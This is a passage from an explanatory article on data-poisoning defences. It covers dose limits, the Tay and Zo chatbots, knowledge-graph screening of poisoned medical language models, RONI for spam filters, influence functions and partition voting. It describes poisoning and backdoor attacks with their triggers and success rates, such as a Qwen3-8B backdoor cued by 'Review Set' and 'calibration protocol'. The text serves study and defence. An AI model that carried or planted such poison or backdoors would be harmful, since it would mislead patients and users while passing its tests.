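Patients like this are common. The unpoisoned models of Jagielski and colleagues gave a tenth of patients 52.5 mg or more and a quarter 21 mg or less. The clinic's limits would change the dose of all these patients, at least 35 per cent of the total, even when the model had not been poisoned.

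Wider limits interfere with fewer patients but allow larger errors. The table compares the clinic's limits with two wider pairs. The middle pair excludes the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of doses in Jagielski and colleagues' data. The widest pair is the full range of doses that *A population study of clinically actionable genetic variation affecting drug response* predicted for about 6,000 people in Qatar.

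| Limits (mg a week) | Largest possible error for a patient who needs 35 mg | Smallest possible error for a patient who needs 60 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 26.25 to 43.75 | 8.75 | 16.25 |
| 15.5 to 52.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 |
| 5.4 to 66.4 | 31.4 | 0 |

The widest limits always allow the correct dose for the patient who needs 60 mg, but they also allow a poisoned model to nearly double the dose for the patient who needs 35 mg.

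A clinic could reduce this trade-off by setting separate limits for each patient. Established formulas estimate the dose from age, height, weight, genes and other medicines. If a formula gave 60 mg, a 25% margin would set the limits at 45 mg and 75 mg, and a correct answer of 60 mg would pass unchanged. The system could also send any answer outside the limits to a doctor instead of replacing it, which is a form of abstention. Doctors already test how quickly a warfarin patient's blood clots and adjust the dose, so they would probably notice some wrong doses later.

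### Closed answer sets

Many models choose from a list instead of producing a number. A bank might allow its lending model to answer only "approve" or "refuse". This restriction helps somewhat, because the model can't produce gibberish or run an attacker's command the way the backdoored language models did. But as with the spam filter, the wrong answer is also permitted, so a poisoned model can refuse every applicant who deserves a loan and approve the rest.

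The bound from the warfarin example doesn't help here. If "refuse" is 0 and "approve" is 1, then *L* is 0 and *U* is 1. For an applicant who should get the loan, *y* is 1, so the error is at most the larger of 0 and 1. The bound is correct, but the error could never be more than 1 anyway.

A poisoned model can often give the wrong answer even when its output is limited to a fixed set of answers. *BadJudge* (2025) poisoned 10 per cent of the training data of models that decide whether a prompt is toxic, and the poisoned models called toxic prompts non-toxic 89 per cent of the time.

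The bank could set a useful limit on the interest rate, since Jagielski and colleagues also poisoned interest rate predictions in their experiments. If the cap is two percentage points above the right rate, the borrower overpays by at most two points. For the decision to approve or refuse a loan, the bank's best option may be to remove the answer that does the most harm. A model that can only "approve" or "refer to a loan officer" can't wrongly refuse anyone, although it can still approve bad loans, and the officers have to review everyone it refers.

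### Blocked topics: Tay and Zo

A chatbot can't work from a short list of answers, so its designers may forbid certain subjects and allow everything else. Microsoft took this approach after its Twitter chatbot Tay failed in March 2016. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), users got Tay to post antisemitic and other offensive messages almost immediately, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours.

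It is unclear how much of the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from learning, though it is often listed as a poisoning attack. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which could repeat a user's words without any change to the model. Fortune (2016) reported that the more racist conversations Tay absorbed, the more it talked to others in the same way, which would be poisoning. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, likewise describes Tay using such language unprompted with innocent users. Neither account cites training records that could separate learning from repetition. In the apology quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that "exploited a vulnerability", but did not name the vulnerability. Learning probably played some part, but Tay is weak evidence for how quickly users can poison a model.

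A topic block acts on the post whether the model learned the words or only repeated them. Zo, which Microsoft released in December 2016, refused to discuss politics, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* found that it would not talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter either. The block ignored context, sometimes to users' detriment. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a writer told Zo about being bullied for being Muslim, and it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion.

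The topic block also failed at times. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* describes how BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to ignore religion. Microsoft said it had corrected the fault. Unlike dose limits, which keep the error in any permitted dose within a known amount, a topic block doesn't limit how offensive a sentence it misses can be. Free text therefore needs screening that checks what each sentence claims.

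### What a limit needs

The limits *L* and *U* have to come from a source that the attacker has not reached. If a hospital sets *U* at the 90th percentile of the doses in its training data, an attacker can raise it by adding records with the highest dose. When such records make up 8 per cent of the data, *U* moves to about the 98th percentile of the genuine doses, and at 20 per cent it becomes the highest dose. A dosing formula fitted to the poisoned data has the same weakness. The hospital would do better with limits from a clinical trial or prescribing guidance that predates the data.

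A limit taken from an untampered source can still be wrong for a particular group of patients. In the Qatari study, 5 per cent of people had a predicted dose of 49 mg or more, compared with 13 per cent of the European patients in a clinical trial. An upper limit of 49 mg that suited the Qatari group would therefore underdose more than twice as large a share of the European group.

A limit also helps only if larger errors do more harm, because it only turns large errors into smaller ones. This is plausible for warfarin, though the direct evidence here is limited. In *Evaluation of CYP2C9- and VKORC1-based pharmacogenetic algorithm for warfarin dose in Gaza-Palestine*, 23 of the 42 patients who took more than a standard formula predicted had bled, compared with 21 of the other 57. The study was small and did not measure whether a larger excess caused more bleeding.

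Some numerical outputs fail this condition completely. If a model reads account numbers from invoices, a company could restrict its output to the range its bank uses. But if the model gets one digit wrong, the payment goes to a stranger, however close the wrong number is to the right one.

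## Screening medical answers against a database of known relations

A numerical limit can stop a model from recommending ten times the right dose, but to catch a false claim such as "aspirin treats a bleeding stroke", a defender has to check whether the claim is true. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on false medical articles and then screened the models' output against a database of medical knowledge.

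### False articles in The Pile

The Pile is a public collection of text for training language models, drawn from 22 sources. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts these sources by whether an outsider could plant text in them if someone collected them again today. It classes Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable, and the PubMed archives of medical research as stable. PubMed supplies most of the medical content, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4 per cent of the medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources.

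According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5 to write 5,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, on every topic they attacked, and kept other topics as controls. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, described one fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A batch of 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

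The researchers then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one clean and six poisoned. The training program replaced a random 0.5 or 1 per cent of the text with false articles during training, leaving The Pile itself unchanged, so no filter had a chance to remove them. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 1 per cent is 314 million. Since 50,000 articles contain only about 30 million tokens, a model at the higher rate would have trained on each article in its field about ten times. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more misinformation on the attacked topics and more harmful content on medical subjects the articles had not covered.

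To find out how little poisoned data was enough, Alber and colleagues ran tests on the topic of vaccines, lowering the poisoning rate step by step. The tests included models with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 105 billion tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

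To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, and let it continue for at least 30 tokens. Reviewers then read hundreds of these passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether each could harm a patient. The openings contained no trigger, so any user asking about vaccines could have received the same text.

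The quoted 4.8 per cent is more likely a rise in percentage points than a relative increase. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001 per cent rate. If both figures describe the same test, a relative increase of 4.8 per cent would be only about a third of a percentage point. Reviewers reading hundreds of passages could not have detected so small a change, yet Alber and colleagues found the increase statistically significant.

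One million tokens is about 2.4 times the amount in the 250 documents that planted Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The two attacks may scale differently, though, because ordinary text contains much accurate writing about vaccines, and more of it might weaken the effect of the false articles. Alber and colleagues assumed that the percentage of poisoned training data matters when they estimated the cost of attacking a larger model. For Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, they estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, costing less than $100. They did not test that estimate, but even if it is right, an attacker could easily afford the articles.

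### Why the medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and two medical parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. The researchers calculated the probability that a model gave to each option and took the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. They averaged over every possible order of the options, because language models tend to favour certain positions.

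A test like this can miss false beliefs because few of its questions concern them. The clinical knowledge part of MMLU has 272 questions, so a model that gets three more of them wrong loses about one percentage point. The standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about three points, so a model could have learned several dangerous falsehoods without its score changing noticeably.

A multiple-choice test can also miss a change in the model, because it marks the true answer correct whether the model favors it strongly or only slightly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained others on the true versions. With 500 statements per country, one small model still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. In those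 cases, though, the true capital's average advantage fell from 18.4 to 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit) per token, which means it went from being roughly 100 million times as probable per token as the false capital to 1.16 times.

In three model families, some written answers gave the false capital even though the true one had a slightly higher probability. Tian and Rizoiu also used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. Training on the false capitals changed 63 of the small model's picks from the true capital to the planted one. In 26 of these cases, the model still passed the direct test for that country.

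Comparing scores before and after training would not have exposed the poison either. Tian and Rizoiu trained a larger model on false statements about capitals, and its accuracy on all 14,042 MMLU questions fell by 4.39 percentage points. The same training with true statements lowered it almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be chance. False statements about the spleen lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, only 0.21 points more than true ones did. A developer who saw the lower score would have attributed it to the extra training, which did cause most of the drop.

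An attacker can also plant false medical facts by editing the model directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters planted incorrect biomedical facts while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. This attack requires access to the finished model, but it creates the same problem for a hospital that relies on benchmark scores.

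In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose open-ended tests in which a model works through a diagnosis or writes a treatment plan. They argue that manipulated reasoning is more likely to show up in these tests than in a short exam question. They have not tested this on poisoned models, but it is consistent with the vaccine experiment, where reviewers found the damage by reading what the models wrote. An open-ended test still has to include the poisoned topic, and the tester usually won't know which topic that is.

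### From a sentence to a lookup

Before building the screen, Alber and colleagues tried three simpler remedies on poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful advice, supplied relevant research summaries from a store of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced the amount of harmful text. However, the models had not learned to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot might benefit more from the first two remedies.

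The screen checks each passage after the model has written it, without changing the model. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triplet of a starting concept, a relation and a target concept, such as "appendectomy / may treat / appendicitis". The researchers used a graph called BIOS, which a program had compiled from PubMed. After they removed synonyms, it contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

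The screen works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and lists its medical claims as triplets. Its instructions are to leave out claims that are too vague.
2. A small language model called MedCPT converts each phrase into 768 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings receive similar numbers. The screen uses these to find the closest concepts and relation in the graph. "Lung cancer" can then match "lung carcinoma", although an exact match takes priority if there is one.
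3. The screen checks whether the graph contains the resulting triplet.
4. If the original claim contained a negation, the screen reverses the result.
5. It flags a claim that fails the check.

The negation step is there because the graph lists what drugs do and rarely what they don't do. In early versions, MedCPT tended to match "does not treat" with "may treat", which reversed the meaning. The supplement illustrates the correction with a true claim about aspirin and haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). The table shows each step for that claim and its false opposite.

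| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the passage | Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke | Aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke |
| Closest triplet in the graph's terms | aspirin / may treat / haemorrhagic stroke | aspirin / may treat / haemorrhagic stroke |
| Is the triplet in the graph? | No | No |
| Negation in the claim? | Yes, so reverse the result | No |
| Verdict | True | False, so flag it |

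The screen treats every positive claim as false unless the graph supports it. It therefore needs no list of known falsehoods and can catch misinformation that nobody has seen before, but it also flags true claims that the graph doesn't contain.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

In the researchers' test, the screen flagged 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages. This share is called recall, and it was lower for individual claims, at 81.3 per cent. A harmful passage often contains several false claims, and the screen may need to catch only one of them to flag the passage.

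For whole passages, the supplement gives a precision (the share of flagged passages that really were harmful) of 80.3 per cent and an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. The three figures agree, because

2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857.

Artsi and colleagues report a precision of 81.3 per cent, but that would give an F1 of 86.3 per cent. They may have copied the recall for individual claims by mistake.

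In a hospital, the share of warnings that are justified could be far below the screen's precision of 80.3 per cent, because precision depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful answers are. Suppose a hospital's model writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. At a recall of 91.9 per cent, the screen catches about 92 of them and misses 8. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound answers, which is 495, staff have 587 flagged answers to review. Only 92 of these, or 16 per cent, are harmful.

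If a poisoned model gave harmful answers 7 per cent of the time, the same screen would catch about 643 of the 700 harmful answers in 10,000 and wrongly flag 465 sound ones. Its precision would then be 58 per cent. A sudden rise in the share of flagged answers could therefore be a useful warning, if staff know the usual level.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is only an assumption, and the published figures imply a much higher one. The supplement gives the screen's accuracy, the share of all passages it judged correctly, as 78.1 per cent. Combined with the precision and recall, this implies that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful and 285 were sound. The screen caught 657 of the harmful passages and missed 58, but it also flagged 161 of the sound ones, or 56 per cent.

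The F1 score is easy to misread because so many of the test passages were harmful. A screen that flagged every passage would have had a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 71.5 per cent and an F1 of about 83 per cent. The actual screen's F1 was 85.7 per cent, only slightly better.

The researchers also ran a version with claims extracted by hand instead of by GPT-4. The same calculation gives that version a false-alarm rate of about 22 per cent, apparently on a different mix of passages. The next table applies all three rates to the hospital's 10,000 answers, with recall fixed at 91.9 per cent.

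| False-alarm rate | Harmful answers caught, out of 100 | Sound answers flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 92 | 495 | 16% |
| 22% (manual extraction) | 92 | 2,178 | 4% |
| 56% (GPT-4 extraction) | 92 | 5,544 | 1.6% |

For half of the flagged answers to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 per cent. At 56 per cent, staff would have to read more than half of the model's answers. Real answers may differ from the test passages, so these rates may not hold at a particular hospital. But the 91.9 per cent recall alone is a poor guide to whether a hospital would have enough staff to review the flagged answers.

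NYU Langone says the screen works in near-real time, on consumer hardware and with any language model. The lookup may well run on an ordinary computer, but the main experiments also used GPT-4 to extract the claims, so a hospital would need either that service or a local replacement.

### A similar screen with graded scores

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a screen that does not require the graph to contain a claim's exact triplet. FAITH finds the shortest path through the graph between the two concepts in a claim and scores how well that path supports the claim. The score is higher when the relations along the path resemble the one in the claim, and lower when the path is long or passes through very general concepts, which connect to almost everything. Scores run from −1 to 1, and an answer's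 score is the average over its claims.

Twenty British clinicians, each with at least five years' experience, rated answers from two language models and an official source to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which leaves about half the variation in the ratings unexplained. Common measures of text similarity had lower correlations, one of them only 0.081.

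FAITH was less reliable at finding the claim that made an answer wrong. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they had faulted, and FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6 per cent of cases, the clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. This ranking would help a doctor review a flagged answer, but it isn't accurate enough to correct the answer automatically.

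Zhou and colleagues also used the scores to decide which answers to withhold. When they withheld the lowest-scoring 5 to 50 per cent of GPT-4o's answers on MedQA, accuracy on the remaining answers improved, and by more than when they withheld the answers the model was least certain about. A system that withholds half its answers would be of limited use to a busy clinic, though. The experiments tested FAITH on the ordinary errors of language models, so they don't show how well it would catch errors caused by deliberate poisoning.

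### What the lookup misses

A graph that lacks many true facts can make a screen almost useless. Alber and colleagues tried replacing BIOS with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large reference collection that links medical vocabularies. UMLS contained only about 11 per cent of the true relations they needed and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy. Recall rose to 94.5 per cent because the screen flagged nearly everything. The published figures imply that it flagged about 92 per cent of the sound passages, yet its F1 score was 81.8 per cent.

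Zhou and colleagues also used the UMLS, so their results suggest that graded scores and longer paths can make up for some missing facts. Their method, FAITH, also treats missing concepts differently. If a concept in a claim isn't in the graph, FAITH labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. This avoids penalising an answer for mentioning a new drug, but it also leaves false claims about the drug unchecked, so an attacker could choose topics that the graph doesn't yet cover. A hospital has to decide whether unknown claims should pass, fail or go to a person for review.

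A related gap arises because GPT-4 is instructed in the first step to prefer a few reliable claims over a long list and to omit anything vague. A passage that says a vaccine "raises serious questions" may frighten a patient without containing a triplet to look up. The graph also has few kinds of relation, mostly about what treats, causes or diagnoses what. "Opening the skull is safe without anaesthesia" does not fit any of these well, so the result would depend on which relation MedCPT ranked closest.

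Triplets also leave out amounts and circumstances. "Aspirin may treat headache" is true, but it is dangerous advice for someone whose headache comes from bleeding in the brain. The lookup accepts the sentence because it has no information about the patient. It also accepts "warfarin may treat blood clots" whatever the recommended dose, so a system that gives doses would need numerical limits as well.

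A model trained on misinformation can reproduce a misleading account without its most obvious falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Of the trained model's 36 answers, 15 asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. These answers often omitted the inflated number. When the researchers used the correct figure of 24 in the training posts but kept the wording about arrests, the model's answers still mentioned arrests. A screen that checked only the number would have passed those answers. Medical misinformation can also combine a true figure with misleading wording.

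The lookup can't detect what an answer leaves out. Artsi and colleagues describe an evaluation of discharge summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 47 per cent omitted clinically relevant information, including symptoms and examination findings. No one had poisoned the model, but an attacker could teach a model to omit a warning about a drug interaction, and every remaining sentence would pass the lookup. To catch this, a hospital would need a separate list of what an answer on each subject must contain.

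The graph itself can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of errors by deliberately damaging the UMLS. FAITH performed worse when they deleted 20 per cent of the concepts, and also when they added 20 per cent more relations at random. An attacker who wanted a particular false claim to pass a direct lookup would need far fewer changes, because adding one triplet is enough.

An attacker may not need access to the database to add a false relation. BIOS draws its relations automatically from PubMed, so a fraudulent paper in PubMed could enter both the graph and the training data of a medical model. The lookup would then confirm the model's error. Using an older copy of the graph would keep out recent fraud, but it would also flag recent discoveries. It might still endorse outdated treatments too, since PubMed, as TechSpot notes, contains some that better evidence has since replaced.

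## Held-out tests and the poisoned spam filter

A lookup needs a database of accepted facts, and most tasks have none. A defender can instead test whether a model makes more mistakes after training on a new example. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time.

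### How ordinary words became evidence of spam

SpamBayes learns a score for every word from mail that people have already sorted. If *a* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, the score is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

A word's score is near 1 if it points to spam and near 0 if it points to legitimate mail. SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, so that a single occurrence has little effect. To judge a new email, it combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those farthest from 0.5, into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it treats an email at or below 0.15 as legitimate and one above 0.9 as spam, and labels anything in between "unsure", which is a form of abstention.

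Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker could send mail to the victim, who would correctly label it as spam, so the attack needs no false labels. In what they call a dictionary attack, each email contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter trains on these emails, it treats those words as evidence of spam and flags legitimate emails that contain them.

The table shows the effect in an invented inbox of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails after an attacker adds 101 emails containing all three words. The figures leave out the adjustment for rare words.

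| Where the word occurred before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 legitimate emails and 1 spam email | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 2 legitimate emails and no spam | 0 | 0.98 |

In the experiment, the inbox held 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The researchers added 101 attack emails, or 1 per cent, containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real emails.

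The attacker controlled more of the training data than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. According to Nelson and colleagues, 204 of the Usenet emails held 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the inbox. At that ratio, 101 of them would hold about three quarters of all the words in the training set. Capping the number of words the filter learns from any one email would therefore weaken this attack considerably.

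A focused attack is harder to notice because it blocks only one expected email. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. The researchers tried this on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. They describe 300 as 16 per cent of the original training mail, but it is 6 per cent. Guessing 30 per cent of the words in each target changed the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of the targets.

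### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 emails at random for training and 50 for testing, all with known labels. SpamBayes trains once on the 20 emails and once on the same 20 plus the candidate message, and the defender compares the errors on the 50 test emails. After five such draws, the defender averages the results and rejects the candidate if the average rise in errors is large enough. The small training set makes the effect of one message visible, since the candidate is one email in 21 instead of one in 10,000.

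In the first test, RONI separated all 105 dictionary attack emails from all 120 ordinary spam emails. Adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails sorted correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those values would catch every attack without a false alarm. But with only 120 ordinary spam emails tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2.5 per cent.

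The group published a larger test in 2010. RONI again rejected every dictionary attack, but it also rejected 2.8 per cent of harmless legitimate emails and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam. Losing these emails did little damage to the filter, which then correctly sorted 95 per cent of legitimate mail, down from 97 per cent, and 87 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent.

Focused attacks mostly got past RONI. In 2008 it could not distinguish them from ordinary spam, because each attack harms one future email that is unlikely to resemble anything in the test set. In the 2010 test, RONI removed 7 per cent of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. Even with RONI in place, an attacker who knew every word stopped the filter from recognising 79 per cent of the target emails as legitimate.

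RONI also takes a lot of computation. The 2008 design trains ten small filters for each candidate, or 100,000 for an inbox of 10,000 emails. The 2010 version, which the group had not optimised, made training take roughly a hundred times as long. A mail provider could run these tests in parallel, but nobody could repeat a pretraining run for each of the roughly 155 million documents used to train a language model with 13 billion parameters.

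Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needs less computation, which leaves the attack emails in the training data and changes the filter's thresholds. They trained SpamBayes on half the mail and chose new thresholds from its scores on the other half. Under a dictionary attack, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1 per cent of the inbox, so the user would have had to sort it by hand.

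### What a good cross-validation score can hide

RONI uses held-out mail to evaluate one message, whereas ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation evaluates a whole training set by its average error over all *k* held-out parts. Nelson and colleagues used ten parts to measure their dictionary attacks. This method reveals such attacks easily because they affect legitimate mail in every part.

A backdoor has almost no effect on the score, because the test data seldom contains the trigger. If a share *q* of the test inputs carries it, then

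overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy without the trigger + *q* × accuracy with it.

Suppose 1 test input in 100,000 carries the trigger, and the model gets only that input wrong. Its accuracy falls from 100 to 99.999 per cent.

No realistic test could detect such a drop. A test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of not containing the trigger, and a tester would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. For a model with 94 per cent accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 inputs is 0.24 percentage points, which is 240 times the drop. Even if the trigger appeared, it would add only one error to about 600 ordinary ones.

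In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that such tests miss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained both a label beginning "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol". The attack success rate was 80.9 per cent with both phrases present. Accuracy was about 94 per cent when the note was missing or appeared under a different label. A tester who had guessed only one of the two phrases would still have found nothing wrong.

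Some backdoors also affect a model's results on unrelated tests. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that some poisoned language models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and that models became easier to prompt into breaking their safety rules. An unexpected change in such a score is a good reason to investigate, but a normal score is weaker evidence that a model is clean. This also applies to poisoning without a backdoor, since medical benchmarks failed to detect vaccine misinformation that needed no trigger.

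### Poison on both sides of the split

If the attacker poisoned the data before the tester split it, cross-validation can raise the poisoned model's score. A random split puts some poisoned samples into every part, so each model is trained and tested on poisoned samples. The attacker chose the labels on those test samples, so when a model that has learned the backdoor reproduces them, its answers count as correct.

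The dataset of Li and colleagues had 5,000 examples, of which 500 carried the backdoor. With five-fold cross-validation, each test part would hold about 900 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. At the success rates they measured, the backdoored model would match the labels on about 846 of the 900 and 81 of the 100, for a score of 92.7 per cent. A model that had ignored the poison would score only about 85 per cent, because its truthful answers to the 100 poisoned examples would be marked wrong. Someone using cross-validation to choose between the two would therefore pick the backdoored model.

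RONI has the same weakness, because the defender draws RONI's small training and test sets from mail that has already arrived. eCampusOntario notes that some methods of cleaning data require a separate clean validation set. For a mail filter, this might be a few hundred emails that a person has checked. These emails would protect the test from false labels but would not reveal a backdoor.

### Samples that do harm only together

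Testing candidates one at a time can also miss damage that several of them do together. The toy spam filter from the first section had its boundary at 5.5 links, so an email with six links counted as spam. If an attacker adds one email with five links, labelled legitimate, the boundary moves to 5.875 and the six-link email still counts as spam. With two such emails, the boundary moves to 6.1 and the six-link email gets through. RONI would test each five-link email separately, find no new error on the six-link email and accept both.

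Backdoors in language models present the same problem on a larger scale. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor but 250 did. Adding any one of the 250 to a clean training set would therefore have had no visible effect. Testing groups of documents doesn't solve this, because even 5,000 documents form about 12.5 million pairs.

The first small shift in the toy filter shows up in the position of the boundary but not in the error count. A defender who measured how far each sample moved the model could add up many small effects without retraining for every combination of samples.

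### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions try to do this from a single trained model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes them as a substitute for retraining without each example, which usually takes too much computing. The estimated change in the parameters when example *i* leaves the training set is

*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ describes how the example's error changes as the parameters change, and *H* describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change. The defender calculates *H*⁻¹ once and uses it for every example. To estimate the effect of removing a group, the defender adds up the estimates for its members.

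These estimates are often too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compared them with the results of retraining logistic regression models on images, emails and sounds. The estimates fall short mainly because *H* still includes the example whose removal the defender wants to simulate. For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by dividing each estimate by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's own share of the resistance. If *h* is 0.8, the corrected estimate is five times the original.

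Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried the correction on simple poison. They added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that picture. The corrected estimates were close to the true effect, while the ordinary ones were mostly too small. This makes the correction useful for finding a single bad label, but they do not expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

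Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) ran a larger test in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, looking for poison in data for fine-tuning models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the tone of the source, added toxic language, changed facts or skewed the description of social groups. They estimated each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checked the most influential examples for these changes. They report a precision of 85 to 92 per cent. For models with 400 million parameters, estimating influence took less than an hour on one graphics processor, far less computation than retraining for each example.

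After finding the suspicious examples, Thota and Nilizadeh trained the model to undo the examples' effect, which restored 85.3 per cent of its normal behaviour on average. This fell to between 78 and 82 per cent when the attacker knew about the defence and, for example, used less influential samples or spread the poison across training batches. They suggest that a defender without clean documents could treat the least influential training examples as clean. That is risky, because an attacker could design poison to have little influence and so get it into the trusted set.

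The attacks on the spam filter had no trigger, so clean documents could reveal the harm. Li and colleagues had to start from prompts that contained the trigger to trace a backdoor. Their best method, TracIn, takes copies of the model saved during training and, for each one, compares the direction a training example pushes the parameters with the direction that would make the wrong answer more likely. About 84 per cent of the 500 examples it ranked highest were poisoned. Removing those 500 and retraining cut the attack success rate from 80.9 to 5.3 per cent, almost the same result as removing all the poison.

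That result depended on which quantity the researchers measured. When TracIn traced the average error over the whole response instead of the score for the wrong answer, the share of poisoned examples in the top 500 fell to about 50 per cent. Measuring only the explanation before the answer reduced it to 11 per cent, about what random selection would give. Three other methods found few poisoned examples with any measure and left the attack success rate near its original level. Most rankings were close to random when the prompts or target answers did not match the backdoor.

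TracIn could therefore help a developer clean up after someone has found a backdoor, but it offers little help in finding one. Attackers might also learn to manipulate the scores, which *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) says researchers have rarely considered. All these estimates also require the training data. *ToxScreen* points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and that someone inspecting an open model may never have had access to the data.

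## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

A defender who can't find the poisoned samples can still limit how much each one influences an answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each sample is in only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. The vote counts therefore show how many poisoned samples the training data can contain without changing the answer, whatever those samples are.

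### The vote and its certificate

The method has three steps:

1. A hash function turns the content of each sample into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by *k* decides which of *k* parts the sample joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 10,007 goes into part 7.
2. The developer trains one model on each part.
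3. To classify a new input, each model chooses a class, and the class with the most votes is the answer. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The part a sample is assigned to must depend only on the sample's content. If the developer assigned samples to the parts in turn, one extra sample near the start would move every later sample to a different part, and all the models could change. Training also has to be repeatable, because the random choices in ordinary training could change a vote even when the data stayed the same. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the samples in each part and fixed the random seeds.

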